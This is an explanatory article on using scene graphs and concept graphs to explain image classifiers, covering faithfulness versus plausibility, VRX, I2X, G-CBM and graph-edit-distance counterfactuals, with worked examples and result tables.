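# Scene graphs and object-relation graphs as explanations of image and action recognition

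## What a scene graph is and when it counts as an explanation

A scene graph describes an image as a network. Each node stands for an object in the image, and each edge runs from one object to another and is labelled with their relationship. A photograph of a man standing on a boat yields a node for the man, a node for the boat and an edge from the man to the boat labelled "standing on". Johnson, Krishna and colleagues (2015) introduced the format in *Image Retrieval Using Scene Graphs* for image search, where the query was a small graph and the system ranked photographs by how likely the graph was to fit each one. Researchers have since used scene graphs to caption images, answer questions about them, edit them and explain what vision models do.

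Explanation is the least straightforward use of scene graphs. A neural network that labels a photograph "horse riding" gives no reason for the label. A graph of the same photograph, with a person and a horse connected by an edge labelled "riding", is a plausible reason, but nobody can tell by looking at the graph whether it reflects how the network arrived at its label or only describes the photograph correctly.

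### A graph built by hand

Suppose a photograph shows a person in a black helmet riding a brown horse in front of a fence. In its scene graph, the person, horse, helmet and fence are four nodes, each with a name and a box around the object in the image. A property of a single object, such as the horse's colour, is an *attribute*. The four objects make twelve ordered pairs, and each pair with a relationship gets a label called a *predicate*. A predicate and the two objects it joins form a *triple*, written in the order subject, predicate, object, as in (person, riding, horse).

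The order of subject and object matters, since a dog chasing a man is a different scene from a man chasing a dog. That example comes from *Connecting Language and Vision Using Crowdsourced Dense Image Annotations* (Krishna, Zhu and colleagues, 2016), which presented Visual Genome, the dataset used in most later work on scene graphs. Crowd workers described regions of more than 100,000 photographs in short phrases, and the team turned the phrases into graphs. "Man jumping over fire hydrant" gives a triple, "yellow fire hydrant" gives an attribute, and all such fragments together form the photograph's scene graph. The average photograph has 21 objects, 18 attributes and 18 relationships. Relationships may be actions (jumping over), positions (behind) or comparisons (taller than).

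*A Comprehensive Survey of Scene Graphs* (Chang, Ren and colleagues, 2021) formally defines a scene graph as a tuple $SG = (O, R, E)$, where $O$ is the set of objects, each with a category and a set of attributes, $R$ is the set of relationships, and $E \subseteq O \times R \times O$ is the set of triples.

Now take a second photograph with the same person, horse, helmet and fence, except that the person stands beside the horse.

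| | Person riding | Person standing beside |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | person, horse, helmet, fence | person, horse, helmet, fence |
| Attributes | horse: brown; helmet: black | horse: brown; helmet: black |
| Triples | (person, riding, horse); (person, wearing, helmet); (horse, in front of, fence) | (person, standing beside, horse); (person, wearing, helmet); (horse, in front of, fence) |

The object lists are identical, and the graphs differ in only one predicate. Xu, Zhu and colleagues use nearly the same pair to motivate *Scene Graph Generation by Iterative Message Passing* (2017), pointing out that even a perfect object detector would give similar outputs for a man feeding a horse and a man standing by one. Recent surveys still introduce the subject this way. In *Commonsense Reasoning in Computer Vision* (2026), the detector lists a girl, a soccer ball and grass, and the graph adds that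 the girl is kicking the ball.

Drawing graphs by hand does not scale, so researchers train models to predict them from pixels, a task called scene graph generation. Chang and colleagues describe the common two-stage method as a product of three probabilities,

$$P(SG \mid I) = P(B \mid I)\; P(O \mid B, I)\; P(R \mid B, O, I),$$

where $I$ is the image, $B$ the boxes, $O$ the object labels and $R$ the relationships. The system finds boxes, names what is in them, and then picks a predicate for each pair. The last step usually draws on the object names as well as the pixels, and this has a consequence for anyone who wants to use the result as evidence. A generator that has met many riders and few grooms may write "riding" for any person near any horse.

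Some systems label each edge not with a named relationship but with a learned number for how strongly the two objects are connected. The term *object-relation graph* covers both these graphs and scene graphs. Other systems put several relations on each pair of objects, such as distance, direction and contact, which makes a multi-relational graph.

The usual way to extend scene graphs to video is to build one graph per frame and add a tracker, a program that follows each object from frame to frame and gives it a constant identity. For example, person 1 might be standing beside horse 1 in the first graph, mounting it in the fortieth and riding it in the eightieth. This sequence of relations between the two nodes is called a relation chain, and it can describe an action that no single frame contains. If the tracker confuses two people halfway through, the chain records a change that never happened.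 Some datasets avoid this problem by treating each frame as an independent image. *SenBen* (2026), a benchmark of scene graphs for moderating sensitive content, does this with 13,999 frames from 157 films, so its graphs can record that someone is holding a knife but not that they have just picked it up.

### What heatmaps show that graphs miss

The most familiar explanation of an image classifier is a heatmap, which colours each pixel by how much it contributed to the label. For the two horse photographs, a heatmap of the label "horse" would presumably highlight the horse in each. A heatmap of the label "riding" could at best highlight the person and the animal. It cannot show that one is on top of the other, or which of them is riding.

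A heatmap, however, can highlight something that nobody thought to name. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector model, an older technique built on statistics of local image patches. Both classifiers did well on the category "horse" in PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of 9,963 photographs. The neural network's heatmap centred on the horse and rider, but the Fisher vector model's centred on the lower left corner of certain pictures, where a line of text credited the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, which nobody had noticed before. To test the finding, the researchers cut out the tag, which weakened the Fisher vector model's decision considerably but barely affected the neural network's. When they pasted the tag onto a picture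 of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector model's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

A scene graph would probably not have shown that the Fisher vector model relied on the tag, because the tag is not part of the scene and an annotator has little reason to draw a node for it. For a tagged photograph of a rider, the triple (person, riding, horse) is true and a sensible reason to answer "horse", but it wrongly describes how the model reached that answer. The neural network relied partly on padding to recognise aeroplanes. The software adds this padding at the image border to make pictures square, so no graph of the photographed scene could have a node for it.

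### Faithfulness and plausibility

The horse pictures show the difference between three questions that are easy to confuse: whether the graph accurately describes the scene, whether it contains what matters for the label, and whether the model used it.

Truth is the easiest to measure, because a graph can be compared with human annotations. However, annotators label few of the possible pairs (1.6% in the version of Visual Genome that Xu and colleagues used), so a missing edge is weak evidence that no relationship exists. A true graph can still lack relevance. If its triples included only the helmet and the fence, it would be true of both horse photographs but would omit the one fact that distinguishes them. Use concerns the model, so it can't be established by inspecting the picture.

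Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) supplies the standard terms, which vision researchers have adopted from language processing. *Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation is to people, and *faithfulness* is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. A true graph that contains the right triple will be plausible, but it is faithful only to the extent that the model's output depended on what the graph contains. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation the worst case. Their example is a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the attached explanation for the model's real reasoning.

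Scene graphs are commonly scored against graphs that people drew, which conflicts with two of their guidelines. The first is to keep human judgement out of tests of faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. The second is to keep out human-made correct answers, because a method has to explain a model's mistakes as well as its successes. A high score against a human-drawn graph is evidence that the scene graph is a good description, but not that it reflects the model's reasoning. Similarly, *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), which applies the distinction to tasks that combine images and text, quotes a definition by Camburu in which a sound argument for the right answer is independent of how the model decided.

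Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be judged by degree, for particular models, tasks or regions of the input, rather than as all or nothing. Every explanation simplifies, so someone can always find an input on which it deviates from the model, and many papers had already found such inputs for different methods. Judging by degree seems right for graphs, because an explanation that names the rider and omits the source tag may be partly correct about a model that uses both.

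### Graph neural networks and attribution

Many of the systems that take graphs as input are graph neural networks. Each node starts with a vector of numbers that describes its object, and the network repeatedly updates that vector from those of the node's neighbours. Bahi (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, breaks the update into three functions, which combine into one line:

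$$h_v^{(l+1)} = \text{UPDATE}\Big(h_v^{(l)},\ \text{AGGREGATE}\big\{\text{MSG}(h_u^{(l)}, h_v^{(l)}, e_{uv}) : u \in \mathcal{N}(v)\big\}\Big).$$

Here $h_v^{(l)}$ is the vector of node $v$ after $l$ rounds, $\mathcal{N}(v)$ is the set of its neighbours and $e_{uv}$ describes the edge between $u$ and $v$. In the riding photograph, the person node receives one message computed from the horse and the edge "riding" and another computed from the helmet and the edge "wearing". AGGREGATE combines the messages regardless of order, typically by adding them up, and UPDATE merges the result with the person's old vector. After one round the person's vector includes information about the horse. After two it also includes information about the fence, which is connected to the person only through the horse. After $L$ rounds a node has information only from nodes up to $L$ steps away. To label the whole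 image, the network pools all the node vectors into one and classifies that. By then each vector mixes information about several objects, so researchers need a separate technique to find out what mattered for the label.

That technique is attribution, which gives each element of the input a score for how much it contributed to an output. On an image the elements are pixels; on a graph they are nodes, edges or the features of either. Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the output and divides it backwards through the network, layer by layer, so that the scores add up to the output, $\sum_p R_p = f(x)$. If a network gives "riding" a score of 5, the edge between person and horse might receive 3, the horse 1.5 and the person 0.5. Jacovi and Goldberg describe how researchers test such scores by erasure. They remove the top-scoring elements and measure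 how much the output changes (comprehensiveness), or keep only those elements and measure how much of the output remains (sufficiency). These scores assume that the elements contribute independently of one another. That assumption holds less well for graphs than for most inputs, because deleting the horse also deletes every edge that touches it.

### Where the graph stands relative to the model

How much a graph can establish about a model depends mainly on how the two are connected, and there are three arrangements.

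In the tightest arrangement, the model predicts from the graph alone, so anything absent from the graph cannot have influenced the answer. A model that received only the triples in the table above could not have relied on a source tag. This guarantee is weaker when nodes and edges carry visual features as well as names. Xu and colleagues describe each edge in their generator by the visual features of the combined box around both objects, and a predictor that used those features would also receive a good deal of background. The arrangement also doesn't show which triples mattered. Finding that out requires attribution or erasure, and the attribution has to be computed for the output the model predicted. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) trains a graph neural network to classify driving scenes by the action to expect, then computes attribution for the observed action, which may differ from the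 predicted one. When they differ, the top-scoring object is a candidate cause of the driver's behaviour, but the network's own answer remains unexplained.

A second group of methods extracts the graph from inside a trained model. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) cites Interpretable Part Graphs, which organise patterns found in the layers of an image classifier into a hierarchy of object parts. Because a graph of this type depends on the model's weights, it shows something about what the model has learned to represent. It shows less about what the model uses, since a network may encode a pattern that has no effect on the label in question. The names on the nodes are also interpretations, and a unit that responds to saddles in the test pictures may be responding to leather. One check is fidelity in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, which measures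 how often decisions made by the extracted graph itself match the original model's. A match is necessary but doesn't prove that the graph describes how the model decides, since the two horse classifiers also agreed on a great many photographs.

In the loosest arrangement, a separate system draws the graph from the image, and someone then matches it to the model's output. Suppose a classifier answers "horse", a scene graph generator finds (person, riding, horse), and a program presents that triple as the reason. Both of the classifiers that Lapuschkin and colleagues studied would receive the same explanation for the same photograph, although one of them was responding to the tag. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) repeats a test from the literature on heatmaps, in which a method explains nothing about a model if its output stays the same after someone replaces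 the model's weights with random numbers. A separately drawn graph fails this test because the generator never uses those weights. At most, replacing them changes the label, and the choice of triple changes with it. Jacovi and Goldberg similarly say that text generators that learn to write explanations from human examples come with no guarantee of faithfulness. The result is a post-hoc rationalisation, a justification built afterwards without access to the process. It can still help catch errors. If the label is "riding" and the graph has the person standing beside the horse, one of the two systems is wrong and a person should check.

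*SenBen* falls between these cases. Its model outputs the scene graph itself, and the paper calls scene graphs inherently interpretable because "the output is the explanation". This holds up well for the moderation decision. A platform sets its own thresholds for predicates and attributes, a rule applies them to the graph, and anyone can see which triple got a frame blocked. The claim does not extend to the earlier step, where a neural network turns pixels into triples. The network's choice of "holding" over "beside" is as opaque as any other classification. Jacovi and Goldberg caution that inherent interpretability is a claim that needs testing like any other, and this applies fully to the network's step.

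### Graphs among other formats

Wan and colleagues sort explanations of visual recognition into five formats: numerical scores, attention (mainly heatmaps), structured representations, semantic units such as named concepts, and typical examples. They class graphs and decision trees as structured representations. *Explaining What Machines See* (Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad, 2025) gives graph-based methods their own category among explanations of object detection.

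In their survey, Wan and colleagues rate structured formats as easy to understand but hard to build, because somebody has to define the nodes and edges. They rate heatmaps as easy to produce and high in fidelity, their term for faithfulness. But they also give a rating of limited fidelity to methods that explain a model after training, which include most heatmaps. Faithfulness probably depends mostly on how the explanation is connected to the model, and little on its format. Wan and colleagues present these ratings as qualitative tendencies. They measured twelve heatmap methods and six concept-based models on a dataset of bird photographs, but did not measure any graphs.

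## Concept graphs distilled from a trained image classifier

Most image classifiers don't build a graph, but the Visual Reasoning eXplanation framework (VRX) constructs one for them after training. In *A Peek Into the Reasoning of Neural Networks*, Ge, Xiao and colleagues (2021) applied it to GoogLeNet and Xception, both trained on the ImageNet photo collection. VRX finds recurring object parts in the classifier's own features, joins them in a graph, and trains a second, smaller network to reproduce the classifier's predictions from the graph. The scores attached to the nodes therefore come from the second network rather than the classifier.

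Strictly speaking, the result is an object-relation graph, not a scene graph. Its nodes are parts such as a wheel or a bumper, and its edges carry positions and learned numbers instead of predicates. Ge and colleagues call it a structural concept graph.

### Finding the parts and connecting them

VRX builds on an older method, ACE (automatic concept-based explanations), to find the parts that matter for a class. ACE cuts photographs of the class into segments, runs each segment through the classifier to get a feature vector, and groups segments with similar vectors. Each group is a candidate concept. ACE then ranks the candidates by how much the class score rises when the classifier's features shift towards the concept. VRX keeps the top few, four in the published examples.

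When ACE had only 50 photographs of ambulances, most of the concepts it found were in the background, so Ge and colleagues added a filter. Before looking for concepts, they compute a heatmap with Grad-CAM, a common method that uses the classifier's gradients, and black out every pixel below a threshold. The ambulance concepts were then mostly on the vehicle. But if a classifier does use the background, as one of the horse classifiers used a source tag, the filter keeps that evidence only when the heatmap highlights it.

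The paper opens with a photograph of a fire engine, a class whose four concepts are the engine grill, the bumper, the wheel and the ladder. VRX segments the photograph and compares each segment's features with the average vector of each concept. A segment that is close enough becomes the node for that concept. (In the paper, the distance must be "larger than" the threshold, which is presumably a slip.) If no segment matches a concept, VRX uses a dummy node with tiny constant features. VRX repeats this for every class under consideration, so the same photograph also gets an ambulance graph and a school bus graph, each with the segments that best match that class's concepts.

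Every node connects to every other in both directions, so four nodes have twelve edges. An edge from part $j$ to part $i$ starts with the positions of both in the image, $[x_j, y_j, x_i, y_i]$. It also has a trainable number $e^c_{ji}$ for how strongly $j$ feeds into $i$ when the class is $c$. This number is the same for all photographs.

For fire engines, the largest weight is from the bumper to the grill (0.722) and the smallest is from the bumper to the wheel (0.033). The outgoing weights sum to 1.124 for the bumper, 1.115 for the grill, 1.040 for the ladder and 0.715 for the wheel. Ge and colleagues conclude that the grill and bumper are the most discriminating parts of a fire engine. These sums are weak support for that conclusion, because the ladder's total is only slightly lower. Each weight also multiplies a feature vector whose size varies, so a larger weight doesn't necessarily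 mean a larger influence.

### Training the imitator

The second network is a graph neural network. In each round it updates the vector $f^i$ of part $i$ as follows:

$$f^i_{k+1} = W_1 f^i_k + \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}(i)} W_3\, C\big(e^c_{ji} W_2 f^j_k,\ \text{edge}^{ji}_k\big).$$

All classes share the matrices $W$, $\text{edge}^{ji}_k$ is the position information after $k$ rounds, and $C$ concatenates its two inputs. According to the supplement by Ge and colleagues, three rounds reduce each node from 2,048 numbers to 32 and turn each edge's four coordinates into five numbers. Each class graph has four nodes and twelve edges, so its vector has $4 \times 32 + 12 \times 5 = 188$ numbers. A final layer takes the vectors of all the class graphs together and produces one score per class.

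Training minimises the difference between the imitator's output $G(h)$ on the set of graphs $h$ and the classifier's output $F(I)$ on the image $I$:

$$L_d = \lVert \sigma(G(h)) - \sigma(F(I)) \rVert_1,$$

where $\sigma$ puts both on the same scale. This is knowledge distillation, in which one network learns from another's outputs. The correct labels play no part, so if Xception mistakes a fire engine for an ambulance, the imitator should make the same mistake. Ge and colleagues used 400 images per class for training and 900 for testing. During training they also masked out one detected concept at random, so that the imitator had to match the classifier on damaged pictures as well.

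### Why a fire engine and not an ambulance

VRX reads the explanation off the imitator with a gradient. For the graph $h_i$ of class $i$, with its vector $G^i(h_i)$, the contribution to the score $y_c$ of class $c$ is

$$s_i = \alpha_i^{\top} G^i(h_i), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial G^i(h_i)}.$$

Each node and each edge has its own section of the vector, so the sum splits into one signed score per part and one per relationship.

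For the fire engine photograph, all four parts in the fire engine graph and the edges between them have positive scores, which explains why the classifier predicted "fire engine". In the ambulance graph of the same photograph, the segments match the ambulance parts badly, and they and their edges count against the label, which explains why it didn't predict "ambulance". The school bus graph gives a similar result. A single heatmap for "fire engine" doesn't show how the photograph compares with other classes. However, the ambulance graph only measures how badly the photograph fits an ambulance. Unlike a counterfactual explanation, it doesn't identify a change that would have made the classifier predict "ambulance".

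The scores for individual parts are also less independent than they look, because the updates mix information between nodes. A positive score on the wheel may partly reflect the ladder's contribution.

### Matching outputs and matching reasons

An explanation taken from an imitator is faithful to the classifier only if the two work alike. Ge and colleagues report nearly identical outputs from GoogLeNet and its imitator on a photograph of a school bus. When Xception mislabelled a fire engine as an ambulance, its imitator did too. They also compared the two networks on images with one concept masked out. This is a harder test than ordinary photographs, because the imitator has to reproduce how much the classifier's output changes when the concept is removed.

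Even so, two networks can agree for different reasons, as the two horse classifiers did. A more specific problem with VRX is that its node features come from the classifier itself. The 2,048 numbers for a single segment may already contain most of the information needed to tell a fire engine from an ambulance. If so, many different networks could reproduce the label from them, including networks that combine the parts differently from the classifier.

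A more direct test is to edit the photographs and check how Xception itself, rather than the imitator, classifies them. Ge and colleagues took 119 photographs that Xception had misclassified and edited them as the explanations suggested, for instance by replacing a part that counted against the right class with a better example from another photograph of that class. Xception still misclassified only 5 of them. It misclassified 117 when the researchers replaced the bad parts with random patches, and 115 when they swapped good parts for other good parts.

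This is good evidence that VRX can find the parts that contribute to the classifier's errors, but weaker evidence of why they do. A wheel cut from another fire engine may include some red bodywork, and Xception could be responding to that. The swaps also don't establish that the edge weights correspond to anything in Xception.

The best evidence on edges comes from a follow-up, *A Graphical Framework for Knowledge Exchange between Humans and Neural Networks*, in which the researchers deliberately trained a flawed classifier. They trained it on toy buses, military vehicles and tanks, with each class in a different single pose, then tested it on all three classes in all poses. In the explanations of its mistakes, most parts counted in favour of the correct class, while most relationships between parts counted against it. This diagnosis is correct, since pose changes where the parts lie relative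 to one another. However, the researchers knew what to look for, and a fault that shifts positions is about the easiest kind for position-based edges to reveal.

The nodes have a different weakness, because people have to name them ("wheel", "ladder") after looking at some of the segments. But since the names aren't chosen in advance, the nodes can also capture things that nobody would have put in a scene graph. Despite the heatmap filter, the follow-up found a patch of foliage among the four main concepts for school buses and a patch of grass among those for zebras. Both are plausible shortcuts. For example, many school buses in the training photographs may have stood in front of trees.

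### Feeding corrections back into the classifier

VRX explains a classifier without changing it. Two later works let people correct the classifier by editing its class graphs. *The two-way knowledge interaction interface between humans and neural networks* (2024) describes the graph as a "language" between people and networks. In the version with the foliage and the grass, people view one graph per class and choose the best four concepts from a pool of 25. A new graph network learns from the edited graphs, and the classifier then learns from that network. On ImageNet's vehicle classes, edits by people with a background in machine learning raised GoogLeNet's accuracy from 68.78% to 72.28%. Edits by 22 people without that background raised it to 71.13%, and accuracy over all thousand classes barely changed.

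These gains are consistent with the graphs containing something the classifier uses, but they don't prove it. The new graph network trains on correct labels instead of copying the classifier, and the classifier gets another 100 epochs of training with correct labels. Either change could produce gains even if the graphs were not edited. Running the same procedure with unedited graphs would separate the effect of the edits from the effect of the training.

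*Intervening in Black Box* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) replaces the graph with a linear model that imitates the classifier using named concepts such as "oval petals". The model covers only the classes that the classifier most often confuses. ChatGPT lists the concept names, and CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, connects them to image parts taken from the classifier. A program then deletes the concepts that contribute most to errors, and the classifier learns from the corrected model. Across five datasets, three classifiers improved by about one percentage point on average. Because the concepts have names, readers no longer have to guess what they mean, as they did with graph nodes. However, CLIP's matches between names and image parts may not reflect what the classifier responds to, and the linear model doesn't represent how the parts are arranged.

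### Explanations from the classifier's own training

Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does It Look There?*, object to auxiliary models because an explanation that relies on GPT or CLIP is not intrinsic to the classifier and may contain the other model's hallucinations. Their framework, Interpretability to Explainability (I2X), tracks the classifier itself across checkpoints saved during training, without using a language model or a model trained to imitate the classifier.

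I2X clusters the feature vectors of the finished classifier into prototypes, 32 of them for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Each region of an image belongs to one prototype. At every checkpoint, I2X computes a Grad-CAM heatmap and averages it over the regions of each prototype, which gives the prototype's intensity. It then groups images whose class confidences changed in similar ways between two checkpoints and fits a regression from the changes in intensity, $\pi^t$, to the changes in confidence, $C^t$:

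$$\beta^t = (\pi^{t\top}\pi^t + \lambda I)^{-1}\pi^{t\top}C^t.$$

A large entry in $\beta^t$ means that confidence in some class rose as the heatmap moved onto some prototype. The $\lambda$ term keeps the coefficients from growing too large.

The classifier ResNet-50 learned to distinguish 7 from 2 and 6 early in training. A 6 lacks two strokes that a 7 has, a diagonal at the lower centre and a horizontal one at the upper centre. The digits 1 and 9 share more prototypes with 7, and the classifier learned to distinguish them from 7 much later. One prototype alternated between supporting 7 and supporting 2. When Li and colleagues retrained the network with the data in a different order, it began with a different prototype and misread more 7s as 2s, so the explanation applies to one trained network and not to the architecture.

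I2X also produces a different kind of graph, whose edges run between classes and carry the prototypes that shifted confidence from one to the other. It has no edge for a ladder being above a cab. But it is more closely connected to the classifier, since the features, heatmaps and confidences all come from the network under study. The regression still shows only that two things change together during training, and any error in Grad-CAM carries over. Li and colleagues accept part of this when they say they aim to assign responsibility for the model's behaviour, not causality.

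To test whether the ambiguous prototypes matter, they fine-tuned the retrained network without the images that contained one. After one epoch, confusions between 2 and 7 averaged 9.80, compared with 14.80 when all the images were used. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the suspect prototype was an edge between black and orange, found in some images of both cats and dogs. Leaving out those images for part of the fine-tuning lowered confusions from 261.20 to 238.60, but this drop is smaller than the standard deviation of the comparison runs (30.77). None of the runs left out an equal number of other images, so some of the improvement may be unrelated to the prototype.

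### Making the concept graph the predictor

The gap between classifier and imitator disappears if the graph network makes the prediction itself. *Beyond Heatmaps* (Hossain, Amirli and colleagues, 2026) presents such a model, called G-CBM. It cuts an image into overlapping patches and runs each through a pretrained backbone network with fixed weights. It then factorises the patch features into 6 to 16 concepts, which become the graph's nodes, and drops patches that match a concept too weakly. A graph attention network, which learns how much each node should draw on the others, then predicts the label.

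Three of the four test sets contain skin photographs, and the task is to tell melanomas from moles. The fourth contains ambulances and recreational vehicles from ImageNet. Hossain and colleagues emphasise an average relative improvement in AUC of 3.7% over ResNet-50, where an AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The results are less favourable with the other backbones. Each cell below gives the AUC of the ordinary network, then that of G-CBM on the same backbone.

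| Backbone | HAM10000 (skin) | PH2 (skin) | Derm7pt (skin) | ImageNet vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.891 → 0.923 | 0.903 → 0.960 | 0.828 → 0.868 | 0.980 → 0.983 |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.901 → 0.907 | 0.945 → 0.937 | 0.850 → 0.834 | 0.973 → 0.985 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 0.912 → 0.892 | 0.943 → 0.913 | 0.901 → 0.830 | 0.980 → 0.956 |

MobileNet-V2 does worse with the graph on every dataset. The best-looking result is an AUC of 0.960 on PH2 with only two of ten concepts active on average, but PH2 has 200 images, of which about 30 were for testing.

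Hossain and colleagues checked their importance scores by erasure. They set concept nodes to zero one at a time, in order of importance or at random, and measured the area under the resulting curve, where a lower value means that the prediction collapsed sooner. On PH2 the area was 0.742 for the ranked order and 0.899 for the random order, and the gaps on the other datasets were similar. Random order is a weak baseline if most nodes are already inactive, since setting an inactive node to zero changes nothing. But the gap was just as wide on Derm7pt, where nine of twelve concepts were active, so the ranking seems to reflect what the graph network uses.

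G-CBM lacks some of the information that VRX provides. Its importance scores have no sign, so they can't separate evidence for a label from evidence against it. Its nodes pool patches from anywhere in the image without recording positions, so the edges describe how concepts combine but not where they lie. The patch features still come from an opaque backbone, and people must add names such as "pigment-pattern-like" afterwards.

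## Counterfactual edits to scene graphs, and tests with people

Scene graphs can also explain a classifier by comparing two images. *Structure Your Data* (Dimitriou, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2024) starts from an image the classifier has labelled and searches a collection for the most similar image with a different label. The explanation is the list of changes that would turn the first image's scene graph into the second's. For a photograph labelled "bedroom", the list might include deleting the bed and inserting a sofa. This is called a counterfactual explanation because it describes what would have to be different for the classifier to give another label. Unlike VRX, the method uses nothing from inside the classifier, so it works on any model that returns a label, including proprietary ones.

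### Measuring the distance between two graphs

To find the most similar image, the method needs a distance between graphs. An edit can insert, delete or replace a node, or do the same to an edge, and each edit has a cost. The *graph edit distance* (GED) is the total cost of the cheapest sequence of edits that turns one graph into the other:

$$\text{GED}(G_1, G_2) = \min_{(e_1,\dots,e_k)\,\in\,P(G_1,G_2)} \; \sum_{i=1}^{k} c(e_i),$$

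where $P(G_1, G_2)$ is the set of all sequences that turn $G_1$ into $G_2$ and $c(e_i)$ is the cost of edit $e_i$. For an image $I$ with graph $G_I$ and a classifier $f$, the counterfactual is the image $J$ in the collection that minimises $\text{GED}(G_I, G_J)$ subject to $f(J) \neq f(I)$.

The edit costs come from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges concepts in a hierarchy. The cost of replacing one concept with another is the length of the shortest path between them, so replacing "man" with "woman" has a lower cost than replacing it with "helmet". *V-CECE* (Spanos, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) uses the same hierarchy and sets the cost of inserting or deleting an object to its distance from the top. These costs reflect similarity of meaning and do not depend on the classifier. Replacing "man" with "woman" has the same cost whether it changes the classifier's output greatly or not at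 all.

As an example, suppose a classifier labels a photograph "stable". The graph has four nodes (man, horse, bucket and fence) and three triples: (man, standing beside, horse), (man, holding, bucket) and (horse, in front of, fence). The collection has two photographs labelled "racecourse":

- The first has a woman, a horse, a helmet and a fence, with (woman, riding, horse), (woman, wearing, helmet) and (horse, in front of, fence).
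- The second has a man, a horse and a fence, with (man, riding, horse) and (horse, in front of, fence).

In this example, inserting or deleting any node costs 6, and inserting or deleting any edge costs 4. The table gives the costs of the useful replacements, and all others cost 10.

| Edit | Cost to reach first photograph | Cost to reach second photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Replace "man" with "woman" | 2 | |
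| Replace "standing beside" with "riding" | 3 | 3 |
| Replace "bucket" with "helmet" | 5 | |
| Replace "holding" with "wearing" | 2 | |
| Delete "bucket" | | 6 |
| Delete "holding" | | 4 |
| **Total** | **12** | **13** |

Deleting the bucket and inserting the helmet, each with its edge, would also lead to the first photograph, but it would add 20 to the total instead of 7. The distance is therefore 12, and the method selects the first photograph even though the second takes fewer edits. According to the explanation, the classifier would have output "racecourse" if the man had been a woman, riding the horse and wearing a helmet instead of holding a bucket. But the second photograph is also labelled "racecourse", and it contains neither a woman nor a helmet.

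### Approximating the distance with a graph network

To compute the distance exactly, an algorithm has to match the nodes of one graph to those of the other. Two four-node graphs have 24 one-to-one matchings, and two fifteen-node graphs have about 1.3 trillion, before counting insertions and deletions. The problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time as graphs grow. Comparing every pair of images in a collection of 500 also requires 124,750 comparisons.

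Dimitriou and colleagues reduce the work in two ways. They use a faster algorithm that treats the matching as an assignment problem, like assigning workers to jobs, and may miss the cheapest sequence. The "ground truth" distances in their experiments are therefore approximate too. They also run this algorithm on only about half the pairs and train a graph neural network to predict the rest. The network turns each graph into a vector,

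$$h_G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(u_i + \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}(i)} u_j\Big),$$

where $u_i$ is the vector of node $i$ and $n$ is the number of nodes. Each node's vector starts from a standard numerical representation of its name, in which similar words have similar numbers. Training adjusts the network so that distances between vectors match distances between graphs:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\lVert h_{G_1} - h_{G_2}\rVert^2 - \text{GED}(G_1, G_2)\big)^2\Big].$$

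(The paper prints the loss without the outer square, but the network could minimise that version by giving every graph the same vector.) The search then picks the differently labelled image whose vector is closest in direction to the original image's. The method computes the edits only for that image.

The formula for $h_G$ has no term for predicates, so the network receives the objects and which of them are connected, but not how they are related. Two photographs that differ only in whether the person is riding the horse or standing beside it would get identical vectors, so the network couldn't distinguish them during the search. Predicates do affect the training distances and the final list of edits.

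The time savings are also modest. On a set of bird photographs, training the network took 32,691 seconds, compared with 46,220 for running the faster algorithm on every pair. On two sets of everyday scenes, training the network saved 13% and 14%. After training, retrieval takes a fraction of a second, but the training set includes the graphs that the network will later search.

In *SCENIR*, Chaidos, Dimitriou and colleagues (2025) trained the method on 11,000 graphs and tested it on 1,000 unseen ones. It was the worst of the five methods compared at ranking the correct counterfactual, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.107 (a score of 1 means the correct graph always comes first). Their own method scored 0.150, which is still low. It learns by compressing and reconstructing graphs, so it needs no precomputed distances, and the whole process took about 8 minutes instead of about 3 hours.

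### Graphs compared with sets of concepts

The main baseline for Dimitriou and colleagues is a 2023 method by Dervakos and colleagues that describes each image as a set of concepts. A set does not count repetitions, so one cyclist and a crowd of cyclists get the same description. It also does not record whether a helmet is on the rider's head. The method can attach relationships to concepts, as in "person riding motorbike", but this still loses information. If someone sits on a motorbike in a shop while another motorbike stands in the road outside, the set records that a person is riding a motorbike, that a motorbike is in a shop and that a motorbike is on a road, but not which motorbike the person is riding.

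A second baseline, by Vandenhende and colleagues (2022), has access to the classifier's internals and swaps image regions between photographs. Dimitriou and colleagues compared all three methods on 422 bird graphs from the CUB dataset, with a ResNet-50 as the classifier. For everyday scenes, they used two subsets of 500 Visual Genome graphs, one random and one chosen for its many relationships, and a classifier that recognises types of place. The last column of the table shows how often a method's first choice was the nearest graph by GED.

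| Images | Method | Average edits | Average GED | Nearest graph chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Image regions | 13.13 | 257.20 | 2% |
| Birds | Concept sets | 11.73 | 263.80 | 2% |
| Birds | Scene graphs | 10.50 | 211.69 | 19% |
| Scenes, many relationships | Concept sets | 12.20 | 128.67* | 25% |
| Scenes, many relationships | Scene graphs | 12.11 | 122.41* | 25% |
| Scenes, random | Concept sets | 19.67 | 186.77* | 20% |
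| Scenes, random | Scene graphs | 19.72 | 180.67* | 21% |

*Only for queries where the two methods chose different images.

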